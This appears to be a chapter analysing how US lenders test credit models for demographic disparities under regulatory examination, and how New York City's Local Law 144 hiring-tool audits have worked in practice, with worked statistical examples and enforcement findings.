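US banks were testing their lending models for disparities between groups long before anyone released a fairness toolkit. Many people in the industry attribute this to bank regulators, whose examiners ask to see the tests. On this view, firms measure disparities when someone with power over them will check, and an easy formula makes little difference otherwise. Convenience cannot fully explain the banks' testing, because employers could have calculated the same ratios just as easily, and far fewer do so routinely.

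*The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) provides most of the evidence, and draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about how US lenders test their models. Outsiders have rarely seen this testing, partly because regulators keep their examinations confidential.

### Examiners instead of complaints

Two federal laws forbid discrimination in lending. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers mortgages and other housing loans, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covers all credit. A rejected borrower can sue under either, much as a rejected job applicant can sue under Title VII, but lending regulators work very differently from employment regulators.

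Someone who suspects an employer of discrimination must first complain to the EEOC, which investigates and then either sues or notifies the person that they may sue. The EEOC relies almost entirely on such complaints. This works poorly for screening software, because a rejected applicant may not know that other groups fared better.

Bank regulators such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) can examine a lender even if they don't suspect it of anything. Examiners visit its offices, look for evidence of discrimination and can direct it to fix weaknesses in its controls. If it doesn't, they can start formal enforcement proceedings. A third law, from 1975, makes lenders disclose data on individual mortgages, so people outside the agencies can look for patterns too. However, the rules cover only firms that lend to consumers, not the companies that sell those firms credit scores.

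### What practitioners say makes them test

Every participant at a covered lender described a unit responsible for fair lending, and almost all believed that regulators expected them to test their models. One lawyer said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". The lawyer's institution looked for fairer models mainly to "avoid an unpleasant fair lending exam" and worried less about lawsuits. A vendor said of lenders in general: "They do it because they're afraid of regulation." Fair lending staff also used that fear to persuade colleagues. When a regulator announced a settlement with another lender, one team would tell colleagues that the standard had just risen.

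A participant familiar with the insurance industry had seen no regular testing there and expected none until a law required it. Another lawyer pointed out that testing without a legal mandate can add to a firm's legal risk, presumably because the firm then has a record of a disparity it did nothing about. But a lender that faces examinations is also in trouble if it has no test results to show.

These accounts are fairly convincing about motive, since saying that an employer acts out of fear does not flatter it. But fair lending staff and vendors owe much of their work to regulation, so they may overrate its influence. Black and colleagues approached more than 100 people, partly through their own contacts, and interviewed nobody from a smaller lender or a state regulator. They warn that participants may have left things out because of legal sensitivities, and that views have probably changed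 since the interviews.

The study also has no comparison group. Lending differs from hiring in several ways besides inspection: banks automate many of their decisions, record who repaid and already employ people to check their models for financial risk. The interviews therefore show that examinations drive fairness measurement inside large lenders, but they do not show that examinations would do the same for employers, or that firms never measure without them. The Dutch insurer described earlier was adding fairness techniques before any law required it, though it expected one.

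### From risk rating to disparity test

Lenders' procedures vary a good deal, but participants described similar stages. The bank first rates the model's risk, based mainly on how directly the model affects consumers. Models that approve loans or set interest rates get the full set of tests, while models that customers never encounter may get a much lighter review.

Reviewers then check the input variables to prevent disparate treatment. They reject protected characteristics, ask whether each remaining input has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness, and test whether any input predicts a protected characteristic closely enough to act as a proxy. Many banks keep a red list of banned variables, a yellow list of those that need more analysis, and a green list of those they can easily defend.

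This is manageable with a few dozen inputs. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) reports that examiners found auto lenders that used models with more than a thousand inputs and had no adequate process for reviewing them before use. The lenders kept any input that appeared to add accuracy, without assessing how much it added.

To compare outcomes, the bank needs to know which group each applicant belongs to, and outside mortgage lending it usually does not. Hall, Cox and colleagues (2021), in *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*, write that lenders may not collect race and ethnicity for other loans, whereas Black and colleagues write that lenders have the option and avoid using it. (The regulation has an exception for a lender's own testing, which probably explains the difference.)

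Most lenders estimate race instead, with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines what a surname suggests about race with what an address suggests:

$$\Pr(r \mid s, g) = \frac{\Pr(r \mid s)\,\Pr(g \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} \Pr(r' \mid s)\,\Pr(g \mid r')}$$

Here $r$ is a racial or ethnic group, $s$ a surname and $g$ a neighbourhood. $\Pr(r \mid s)$ is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and $\Pr(g \mid r)$ is the share of the whole group that lives in that neighbourhood. The formula assumes that within a group, surnames do not depend on where people live.

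Suppose, with only two groups for simplicity, that half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white, and that the applicant's neighbourhood is home to 0.02% of the country's Black population and 0.005% of its white population. The estimated probability that the applicant is Black is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.02}{0.5 \times 0.02 + 0.5 \times 0.005} = 0.8$$

A bank can then classify the applicant as Black if 0.8 meets its cut-off, or it can instead count the applicant as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a white one. The second method avoids discarding people whose race is hard to guess.

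Either way, the estimate can distort the result. For example, half a bank's applicants might each have an 80% chance of being Black and a 20% chance of being white, and the other half the reverse. If the bank approves 45% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants wherever they live, the true impact ratio is 0.75. But counting each applicant partly in both groups mixes the two approval rates, so the bank would calculate 49.8% for Black applicants and 55.2% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. This example is deliberately extreme, since BISG gives many real applicants probabilities closer to 0% or 100%. If approvals follow neighbourhood more than individual race, the error is also smaller, or the disparity may even look larger than it is.

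Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2021) gives the most detailed public description of the disparity tests. Upstart runs an online lending platform whose AI model uses information about applicants' education. Two advocacy groups objected in 2020 that this could disadvantage communities of color, and Upstart and the groups agreed to appoint Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, as an independent monitor.

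For decisions with two outcomes, such as approval or denial, lenders use the adverse impact ratio (AIR). The AIR divides each group's rate by that of a comparison group fixed in advance, usually non-Hispanic white applicants or men. The impact ratio instead divides by the highest group's rate. At Upstart, Asian applicants were approved at a higher rate than the comparison group, so dividing by the highest rate would have made the disparity for Black applicants look larger.

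For amounts, such as an interest rate or a credit limit, lenders use the standardised mean difference (SMD):

$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\text{average for protected group} - \text{average for comparison group}}{\text{standard deviation across all applicants}}$$

If Black borrowers pay 18% on average, white borrowers pay 16.5% and the standard deviation is 6 percentage points, the SMD is 1.5/6, or 0.25. Lenders also use the SMD when a model's score is only one factor in the decision.

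The monitor looked for alternative models only if a disparity was both statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice, meaning an AIR below 0.90 or an SMD above 0.30. In its experience, many lenders used the same thresholds. The AIR threshold is stricter than the four-fifths rule. The SMD threshold is harder to interpret, because it depends on how widely the lender's prices vary. In the example, the gap of 1.5 points costs a borrower about $150 a year on a $10,000 balance and falls below the threshold. If the lender's rates had a standard deviation of only 4 points, the same gap would give an SMD of 0.375 and prompt a search. At Upstart, only the approval disparity for Black applicants crossed either threshold.

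Equal opportunity and equalised odds seldom appear in these procedures. Hall and colleagues, several of whom worked for lenders or for firms that advise them, explain that academics have focused on error rates, while regulators and courts have looked at who gets loans. A lender that chose models by error rates alone could worsen its adverse impact ratio (AIR).

One lawyer's institution used a test closer to calibration. It compared the model's predicted default rates for each group with the group's past default rates, and rated the model low-risk if the predicted gap between groups was no wider than the past gap. Almost any accurate model would pass, no matter how few Black applicants it approved.

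### The search for a less discriminatory algorithm

If the tests reveal a disparity, many lenders look for a less discriminatory algorithm. Most participants described drop-one analysis, in which the bank removes one input, retrains the model, records the accuracy and the disparity, then puts the input back and repeats the process with the next one.

Drop-one analysis suits a traditional scorecard but works poorly for machine learning. If two inputs carry much the same information, removing either one changes little, because the model relies on the other. Relman Colfax notes that inputs that look harmless on their own can also produce a disparity in combination. With a thousand inputs, drop-one analysis means testing a thousand models. Testing every pair would mean 499,500, and could still miss the worst combination, which might involve five inputs.

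A few lenders go much further and train thousands of candidate models with different inputs and settings. They discard any that perform more than 1% or 2% worse than the original, then choose the one with the smallest disparity. Legal departments tend to be comfortable with this because no candidate uses race as an input and the lender uses the demographic estimates only to compare finished models.

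A search for less discriminatory models works because many different models can predict almost equally well. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly retrained three common kinds of model on three public datasets, changing only the random parts of the process. The disparity in selection rates typically varied by about 20% between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%.

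Industry critics object that such a search has no natural end, since the next model might always be better. Hays and colleagues answer with a stopping rule. Let $U_t$ be the disparity of the best model after $t$ attempts, $c$ the cost of training another and $b$ the value the bank places on each unit of reduction. The bank can stop when

$$b \cdot \mathbb{E}[U_t - U_{t+1}] \le c$$

The bank cannot observe the expected gain on the left, so their algorithm calculates an upper limit on it that holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The bank could show this limit to a court or an examiner. An examiner could also use the point where a bank stopped to estimate how much the bank valued a smaller disparity.

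In the experiments, training more than about 60 models brought almost no further gains, and each model cost roughly $0.00004 in computing. Real lenders would pay more and might gain less, because they often train on hundreds of thousands of records or more, compared with 3,000 here, and larger datasets probably leave less random variation to exploit. But the experiments did not vary the choice of inputs, and a bank may find larger improvements by doing so.

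Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, suggest that lenders with few resources start with the less demanding step of comparing a handful of model types before fine-tuning any of them. They tried this with five types on 2021 mortgage data.

At the end of the process, if the bank wants to launch a model despite a disparity, it usually prepares a justification memo for the regulator. According to one vendor, the memo describes the model, its variables, its performance, the test results, any viable alternatives the bank found, and the reasons it did or did not adopt them.

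### How much accuracy a bank will give up

The meaning of "viable" in that memo depends on how much predictive performance the bank is willing to lose. Lenders often measure performance by the AUC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

Suppose a bank searches for alternatives to its current model and finds two. The last column assumes that the bank approves 60% of white applicants with each model.

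| | Impact ratio | AUC | Loss of AUC | Approvals per 10,000 Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 (current) | 0.75 | 0.780 | none | 4,500 |
| Model 2 | 0.82 | 0.778 | 0.3% | 4,920 |
| Model 3 | 0.90 | 0.760 | 2.6% | 5,400 |

A bank that tolerates no loss keeps Model 1, one that tolerates a 1% loss adopts Model 2, and one that tolerates a 3% loss adopts Model 3. The strictest and most generous policies differ by 900 approvals.

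Changing the fairness metric would not help the zero-tolerance bank's applicants, because the tolerance set in its model policy removes both alternatives before anyone compares disparities. At a tolerance of 1% or 3%, any metric that ranks the three models in the same order as the impact ratio leads to the same choice of model. The difference in approval rates, for instance, falls from 15 points to 10.8 and then to 6. The choice of metric still matters for deciding whether to search for alternatives, and it can matter afterwards if error rates rank the models differently.

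In practice, many banks accept almost no loss of model performance in exchange for fairness. A former regulator had seen several companies refuse any loss and justify this by their interest in profit. A vendor said "half of my misery in life" came from disputes with modellers, some of whom had argued that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful.

That argument is hard to defend statistically. On a test sample of 10,000 borrowers, 1,000 of whom defaulted, the standard error of an AUC of 0.78 is about 0.009, more than four times the difference between Models 1 and 2. Testing both models on the same borrowers makes the comparison more precise, but often not precise enough to confirm a difference of 0.002. Participants also noticed that some banks let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% through ordinary ageing before they retrain it. Those banks already accept about as much loss of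 performance from ageing as they would from choosing Model 3.

The law doesn't specify a number either. In 2020 the Department of Housing and Urban Development, which enforces the Fair Housing Act, said that an alternative must not impose "materially greater costs". Three years later, as Hays and colleagues recount, it said that some added cost would not by itself rule out an alternative. Inside the bank, the risk team and the fair lending team usually negotiate case by case. Executives make the final decision and may reject a fairer model as too expensive if they accept the legal risk.

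The Upstart monitorship ran into the same problem. Relman Colfax recommended allowing for uncertainty about how any model will perform when judging whether two models perform comparably. The monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement, according to Protect Borrowers' *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024), though Upstart had accepted nearly all the monitor's other recommendations. Advocacy groups had persuaded Upstart to open its model to outsiders without an examination, which counts against the strongest version of the case for supervision. But a monitor appointed by agreement can only make recommendations, while an examiner can give a lender directions and begin enforcement if it ignores them.

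### What examiners accepted

Lenders pay much more attention to what examiners ask for than to anything else. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination based on characteristics including religion, marital status and age, but one engineer said that credit models were mostly tested for discrimination by race and sex. Firms were not very interested in working out how to test for the rest because, as they saw it, "the regulators are fine with what we're doing".

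Testing more characteristics would be complicated because lenders have no equivalent of BISG for most of them, and the more groups a bank tests, the more often a change that helps one group will hurt another. Relman Colfax gives a hypothetical case in which an alternative model raises the AIR for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers it for women from 0.99 to 0.98. A rule against making any group worse off would block the change, but a bank that uses a threshold of 0.90 could accept it because the AIR for women remains well above that level.

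Many banks also separate the people who build models from the people who test them. The builders, whom banks call the first line, have no access to demographic data, because the bank does not want anyone to put race into a model. In some firms, builders cannot see the test results either. One engineer explained that builders might learn only that they had to change the model, but not what was wrong with it. The two teams then sent versions back and forth. Another engineer wanted colleagues to consider fairness while designing a model. The engineer tried to change the arrangement, failed, and cited it as one reason for leaving the company.

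Some banks have started to loosen this separation. In one arrangement, a single team builds the best model it can and formally finishes that stage before testing for disparities. Another bank gives its builders a tool that reports an estimated disparity without revealing anyone's race. The bank limits how often they can run the tool, because someone who ran it 150 times could start to infer the demographic data from the results.

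Worries about disparate treatment have also kept older methods in use. Many published debiasing techniques use group membership during training, and lenders fear that this counts as deciding by race even if the model doesn't use race afterwards. Hall and colleagues thought in 2021 that regulators were unlikely to accept such techniques. Black and colleagues disagree with the legal reasoning but found the belief widespread. One vendor said that regulators had urged lenders to reduce disparities but had not fully approved many of the methods for doing so. Drop-one analysis remained the safe choice because examiners had accepted it for years, even though most participants thought that reducing bias in AI systems would require newer methods.

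Examinations therefore seem to have set both a minimum and, for many banks, something close to a maximum. A compliance officer gains little by improving a procedure that has already passed, and may even invite questions about why the bank did not improve it sooner.

### Vague guidance and the "credible performance"

Regulators never prescribed a metric, a threshold or a tolerance. An engineer who had also worked in regulation had hardly seen two institutions test for bias and search for alternatives in the same way. Regulators even used informal means to convey that they expected lenders to search for alternatives. Lawyers on *The FinReg Frontier*, a podcast from the law firm Troutman, recalled that the CFPB first stated this expectation officially in a comment letter and then pursued it through examinations.

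The adoption of BISG shows that a little guidance can have a large effect. The CFPB described the method in a 2014 white paper, and lenders took this as tacit permission to use it. Participants knew its flaws, but the industry settled on it because it was free, public and apparently acceptable to the regulator. An unintended effect is that lenders now have little reason to ask borrowers for their race, which would give better data. By contrast, no authority set the AIR threshold of 0.90. It seems to have spread through lenders, law firms and consultants, who needed a threshold and found this one defensible.

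Several participants wanted the CFPB to publish a tolerance, and one engineer said a number would make the job easier. Consumer advocates asked the agency for examples of suitable metrics and guidance on when an alternative is viable, according to Consumer Reports' *Consumer groups call on CFPB to protect consumers from discriminatory algorithms*.

A reasonable argument for not prescribing a method is that some lenders then felt free to try new ones. One engineer's firm set a budget and searched as much of the range of possible models as it could afford. Another firm tried adversarial debiasing and found it far more effective than drop-one analysis. If the CFPB had published a list of approved methods ten years earlier, the list would probably have included drop-one analysis but not adversarial debiasing.

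The same freedom let other lenders do very little. One lawyer's bank often did not run statistical tests on models that used ordinary credit data, partly because the rules were unclear and partly because it was not sure what it would change. Some firms justified disparities by pointing to common industry practice, without looking for other models. The engineer with regulatory experience said that many institutions wanted a "credible performance" of a search to show regulators, rather than to find a better model.

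Such a performance can be free of false statements. The bank in the earlier example could train 5,000 candidate models, truthfully report that none matched Model 1's AUC of 0.780, and keep an impact ratio of 0.75. The memo would look thorough, but an examiner who read only the memo might never learn about Model 2, whose AUC was 0.002 lower.

One remedy is for examiners to train models themselves, as the CFPB did at credit card lenders. Its staff found worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants, then applied open-source debiasing tools while keeping each lender's algorithm and credit strategy the same. For most of the models they reviewed, they found alternatives that appeared to reduce disparities meaningfully while predicting about as well. They directed the lenders to search properly for such alternatives, document the business need each model served and set written benchmarks for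 judging whether it met that need. These requirements made it harder for a lender to choose a tolerance after seeing the results, although they did not set a specific one.

The CFPB's own staff used debiasing tools, which also weakens the argument that lenders had to stay with drop-one analysis. However, the agency did not name the tools or say which methods it would accept from a bank. Its account gives no figures for the disparities and, to protect lenders' identities, refers to them in the plural even where a finding may concern only one. The CFPB published the account on the last Friday before the change of administration in January 2025, and has since removed disparate impact liability from its main lending regulation.

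## The case that metrics become a display of compliance: New York City's hiring law

The "credible performance" that some banks put on for examiners fits an argument made by Lauren Edelman, a Berkeley sociologist who spent about thirty years studying how American employers responded to civil rights law. Edelman argued that organisations help decide what the laws that regulate them mean. She called this legal endogeneity, because part of the law's meaning comes from inside the firms it applies to.

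The process begins with an ambiguous law. In 1964 Title VII forbade employers to discriminate, but Congress did not define discrimination or tell employers how to prevent it. Employers wanted to show that they were complying, so their personnel officers and lawyers devised measures such as equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Personnel journals recommended these as protection against lawsuits, often before courts had offered any, and other firms copied them. Managers and lawyers, and later judges, gradually came to treat these measures as compliance itself. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled that an employer could defend itself against some harassment claims partly by showing that the employee had unreasonably failed to use its complaints procedure.

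In 2011 Edelman and her colleagues published a study of more than a thousand federal discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. It found that judges grew more willing to infer that a firm treated people fairly because it had procedures meant to ensure fair treatment, often without asking whether those procedures worked. Compliance is symbolic when the procedures change nothing. Edelman did not think they were all empty, since a good grievance officer can settle a real complaint. But she worried that a court that checks only whether a procedure exists cannot tell whether the firm uses it.

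A fairness metric fits some steps of this account better than others. The law is ambiguous, since Title VII names no metric. Firms and their advisers have filled some of the gaps, as lenders did when they settled on a threshold of 0.90, but the impact ratio itself came from federal agencies. Some vendors already treat the ratio as if it were fairness. The last step, in which a regulator or court accepts the ratio without examining how the firm produced it, matters most and is the hardest to establish. If an examiner recalculates the ratio from the original decisions, it is ordinary evidence and the theory does not apply.

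### How to make a number pass

An employer can get a passing number without falsifying anything by making some of its choices after seeing the results. Statisticians call this p-hacking when a researcher tries many analyses and reports the one that came out significant. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff) describes two equivalents, which are searching for a metric that the system passes, and keeping one metric while adding or removing protected characteristics. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) uses a related term, "D-hacking" or discrimination-hacking, for selecting data or models with more desirable metrics to give a misleading picture of bias. A team can also mislead by accident if it trains hundreds of models and keeps the one with the smallest measured disparity, because it will tend to pick a model whose disparity looks small partly by chance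 in the test sample.

The hypothetical employer from the first section, whose software selects 52% of group A and 38% of group B, could do any of this. The software's impact ratio of 0.73 fails the four-fifths rule, so the employer could instead report equal opportunity, which the software satisfies. If A and B are racial groups and the software selects men and women at similar rates, the employer could report only the comparison by sex.

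The employer could also choose its sample. Suppose those selection rates are the true long-run rates and 100 people from each group apply every month. The monthly ratio would still reach 0.8 or more by chance a little under 30% of the time. An employer that can pick any one of ten months for its report has a better than 95% chance of finding at least one that passes.

The usual remedy for p-hacking is to set the analysis in advance, as medical researchers do when they register a trial. An employer could likewise commit to a metric, a set of groups, a period and a cut-off before anyone looks at the data, but this works only if someone outside the firm keeps the record. Meding and Hagendorff think such remedies are suited to preventing the manipulation of groups, but that defences against choosing a favourable metric are still at an early stage.

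### Local Law 144 and who it covers

New York City's Local Law 144 is a good test of the theory because it prescribes a metric and requires employers to publish the result. The City Council passed the law in late 2021, and it took effect in July 2023 after two delays. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls it the first of its kind in the nation.

The law applies to employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" in hiring or promotion. They must have an independent auditor test the tool each year, post a summary of the results on their website, and notify candidates that the tool is used. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, but not by age or disability. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep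 using the tool without violating this law, though other discrimination laws would still apply.

The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, weighs the output more heavily than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). An employer that gives the software's score 40% of the weight, and an interview and a work sample 30% each, therefore needs an audit. Another employer could use the same software without an audit by giving its score 30% and the other two criteria 35% each, and applicants would have no way of knowing which weighting an employer uses.

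Employers and vendors helped to write this definition. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reviews the 46 comments that the city received in its final round of consultation, and some of the researchers had signed comments. Vendors asked for narrower definitions and more control over audits. Civil society groups wanted to delete the condition that a tool must "substantially assist" a decision, because they expected employers to use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry wanted to keep the condition, and the city kept it. Although the city prescribed the formula, employers decide for themselves whether it applies to them, so New York closely fits Edelman's account in this respect.

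### The scoring rate

For a tool that simply accepts or rejects people, the auditor calculates the impact ratio from selection rates in the usual way. Many tools give each candidate a score instead. For these the city invented a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. With $S$ for the score and $m$ for the median,

$$\text{impact ratio}_g = \frac{\Pr(S > m \mid G=g)}{\max_h \Pr(S > m \mid G=h)}$$

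An earlier draft of the rules compared average scores. The median is less sensitive to a few extreme values, but it shows only what would happen if the employer took the top half of its applicants, and few employers interview that many.

Suppose 200 people apply, 100 from each of two groups, and the employer interviews the 20 with the highest scores.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Among the 20 highest scores | 20 | 0 |
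| Above the median but not in the top 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Below the median | 50 | 50 |
| Scoring rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Share interviewed | 0.20 | 0 |

The employer can truthfully publish an impact ratio of 1.0, the best possible result, even though it interviewed nobody from group B and the ratio at the cut-off it actually used is zero.

Real data show milder versions of the same problem. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) examined a recruitment company that scored 77,460 candidates from 0 to 100 and used 50 as its cut-off. The company had trained ten models, and checking each by sex and by ethnicity gave 20 comparisons. In four of them, the ratio at the median and the ratio at the company's cut-off fell on opposite sides of 0.8 for at least one group, and in three of those four the ratio at the median missed the disparity. With one model, candidates of two or more races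 had a ratio of 0.85 at the median but 0.75 at the cut-off. The city's metric should work relatively well when the cut-off is in the middle of the scale. The two ratios could differ much more for an employer that takes the top 5%.

Filippi and colleagues suggest calculating the ratio at every possible cut-off, then reporting either the average or the share of cut-offs at which it reaches 0.8. For the same model, the ratio for Black candidates reached 0.8 at only a third of the cut-offs. They accept that if the employer has a fixed cut-off, the auditor should use that. All four researchers worked at Holistic AI, a London firm that produced about a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues later collected. The city therefore had a warning from within the auditing industry before the law took effect.

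### How many employers published an audit

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers for audits in autumn 2023, as a job seeker would. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each website and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, only 14 had posted an audit.

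The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may have used no such tool, or one that fell outside the definition. Others may have audited a tool and kept the result to themselves, or posted it where the students did not look. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance," meaning that an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 replied that the law did not apply to them. The sample consisted largely of firms that hire Cornell graduates, and firms that hire warehouse or restaurant staff may behave differently.

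There is some evidence that employers held back bad results. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, yet auditors in the companion study by Groves and colleagues believed that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit. Wright and colleagues learned of an employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

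Withholding an audit can be a sensible legal strategy. The penalty for a single continuing violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. Publishing the audit gives potential claimants evidence if the ratio is low, and even a high ratio does not protect the employer from a lawsuit.

This evidence does not fit Edelman's theory very well. She explained why firms adopt symbols of compliance, but most firms in New York did not adopt even these. Grievance procedures spread because employers believed they would help in court. Publishing an impact ratio offers no such help, so employers had little reason to do it, and the definition let many conclude that they did not need to.

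### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues, a team led from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, posted by 31 organisations, some of them software vendors. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits.

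That result is compatible with finding nine low ratios in 386. The reports that Wright and colleagues examined contained about 30 ratios each, because auditors combine sex with race. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, about half of such reports would contain at least one ratio below 0.8. The low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found all came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined.

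Many employers published ratios that fail the rule of thumb, which counts against the idea that firms routinely manipulate their results until they pass. Firms had little reason to do so, since the law doesn't penalize a low ratio.

A more common problem is that the numbers may have little to do with the employer that posted them. The rules allow an auditor to pool data from several employers that use the same tool. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that appeared to share some underlying results. If there is too little real data, the auditor may use "test data" instead, as 16% of the reports did. In one case the auditor generated candidates' scores with a random number function. Such scores tend to pass any fairness test that ignores qualifications, but they provide no information about the software. In another case, the test data gave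 every group exactly the same selection rate.

Many audits also lacked information about the applicants. In 83% of them, some people had not given their race or sex, and in several the missing people far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has $n$ known applicants, of whom the tool selected $s$, and $x$ further applicants of unknown group might all belong to it, the group's true selection rate lies between

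$$\frac{s}{n+x} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

For example, if the tool selected 100 of 200 known applicants from a group, and the most selected group's rate is 0.55, the published ratio is 0.91. If another 50 applicants whose group is unknown all belonged to this group, the true ratio could be anything from 0.73 to 1.09, depending on how many of them were selected. Under this assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. But the unknown applicants are very unlikely to all belong to one group. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed instead that they resembled the known applicants, the share fell to 28%.

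The formula divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1. Auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison, partly because the rules let them leave out any category with less than 2% of the data. If an auditor drops a small group with the highest rate from the comparison, every other group's ratio goes up.

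The 2% rule makes statistical sense, because a group of four people can have almost any selection rate by chance. But the applicants it excludes are mostly Native American and Pacific Islander. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) of the audit firm Eticas want the city to abolish the rule. Abolishing it would produce many unreliable ratios, and combining several years of data for small groups would probably work better. They also point out that the law does not specify where the data must come from or how old it can be. Some of the published breakdowns made them suspect that the applicants were not New Yorkers.

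Interviews with the auditors explain some of these results. Groves and colleagues spoke to 16 practitioners and other experts between July and December 2023. One auditor said that a dishonest auditor could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", though none said they had done this. Another described a client that had no data on sex and assumed an even split, because the national population is roughly half male and half female. Auditors also guessed race from names, which the city's rules forbid, although lenders routinely do something similar. Some employers treated another of their own departments as the independent auditor.

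Even so, some firms presented the audits as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". One auditor awarded passes even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed anyone. These cases fit Edelman's account well, because having an audit had started to count as evidence of fairness, whatever the audit contained.

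### Enforcement up to late 2026

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law, mostly waits for complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 hotline. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the agency. One caller was advised to complain to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, recount. (Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.)

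The agency had also reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and how companies had posted the results. The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

This is the closest thing in New York to the last step of Edelman's theory, a regulator that accepts a document without examining how a firm produced it. But the reason may be a lack of resources, which the agency blamed, since an official with little time and no statistical training might approve almost any table of ratios. Edelman's judges had come to believe that a grievance procedure was good evidence of fair treatment, and nothing in the Comptroller's findings suggests that the agency believed something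 similar about impact ratios. Courts have been even less involved with the law, and Wright and colleagues noted in 2024 that there was no case law on it.

The agency chose its 32 companies from lists that Cornell and the ACLU had published of employers with audits online. It therefore checked only employers that had at least tried to comply, so an employer that posts a flawed audit may run a greater risk than one that posts none. The agency accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better complaint handling, closer review of audits and demonstrations of the tools. But this pattern may not change soon, because the agency declined to set up a process for finding violators without a complaint, to research why complaints were so rare, or to investigate all the potential violations that the Comptroller had identified.

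Politics may change that calculation. Sam Levine, who previously worked at the Federal Trade Commission, became head of the city agency that enforces the law around the start of 2026, after the Comptroller's report. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, reports that by November he had made the agency's enforcement more aggressive and had more money and staff. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that the city is working on a more concrete strategy for regulating AI's effects on workers and consumers. But hiring software is only one of the agency's many responsibilities, and it is not yet clear how much of the new money will go to it.

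### Whether the law or the metric is to blame

A defender of metrics can reasonably blame New York's weak law rather than the impact ratio. Employers decided whether the law covered them, auditors chose the data, nobody collected the reports in one place and a bad result had no consequences. In the worked example, the same ratio calculated at the employer's real cut-off would have exposed the problem. Wright and colleagues would define covered tools by their purpose, so that the law applied to any software that scores or ranks candidates, however the employer uses it. Gerchick and colleagues would require employers to register each audit with the agency before using the tool.

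These changes would probably help, but industry successfully lobbied for the narrow definition that weakened the law, and employers elsewhere would have the same reasons to lobby. Stricter rules would also give firms more reason to manipulate the impact ratio. If the law set a minimum ratio, as Wright and colleagues suggest, an employer facing a ban on its software might well look for a month of data that meets it.

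Supporters can also point to the value of publishing audit results. Before 2023, hardly anyone outside a company could see how its hiring software treated different groups. One auditor interviewed by Groves and colleagues thought published ratios could support lawsuits or regulatory action, and journalists can use them too. Another thought an individual job seeker would face an impossible burden of proof. Pooling data across employers adds to the difficulty, because a claimant has to show what happened at one employer.

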